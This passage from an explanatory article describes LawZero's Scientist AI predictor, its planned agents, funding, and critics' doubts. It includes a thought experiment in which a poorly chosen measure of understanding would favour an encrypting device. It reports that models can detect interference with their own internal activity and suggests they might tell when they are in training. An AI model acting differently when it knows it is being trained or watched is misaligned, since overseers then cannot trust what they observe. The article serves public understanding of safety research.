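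LawZero also plans to build agents. Bengio told Wiblin that a program could use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose an action based on those estimates. He believes the same kind of mathematics can give such an agent similar guarantees, but the paper published in July 2026 covers only the predictor and leaves agents to future work.

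A user could give this agent the goal of increasing human understanding, but the designer would again need a way to measure understanding. If the measure were compression progress, an accurate predictor would rank the encrypting device highest. The safety goal might prevent the agent from hurting anyone, but decrypting a billion zeros would still not be worthwhile.

### What LawZero has built

So far, LawZero has published more theory than results. Of the three papers on its research page, one reports an experiment, and it tested existing open models rather than the design of Scientist AI. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. A model that can detect such changes might also be able to tell when it is in training.

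LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the system's core components. Bengio and colleagues still list basic empirical checks as future work, including tests of whether rewriting the data by source has the intended effect and whether the predictor is suitably cautious.

Scale is a further obstacle. Bengio says that a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, which means keeping up with the leading companies. According to Wiblin, LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a full-scale model would cost billions. LawZero hopes to lower the cost by reusing much of the data and many of the techniques behind today's models. Critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory, or that it would arrive in time to matter.
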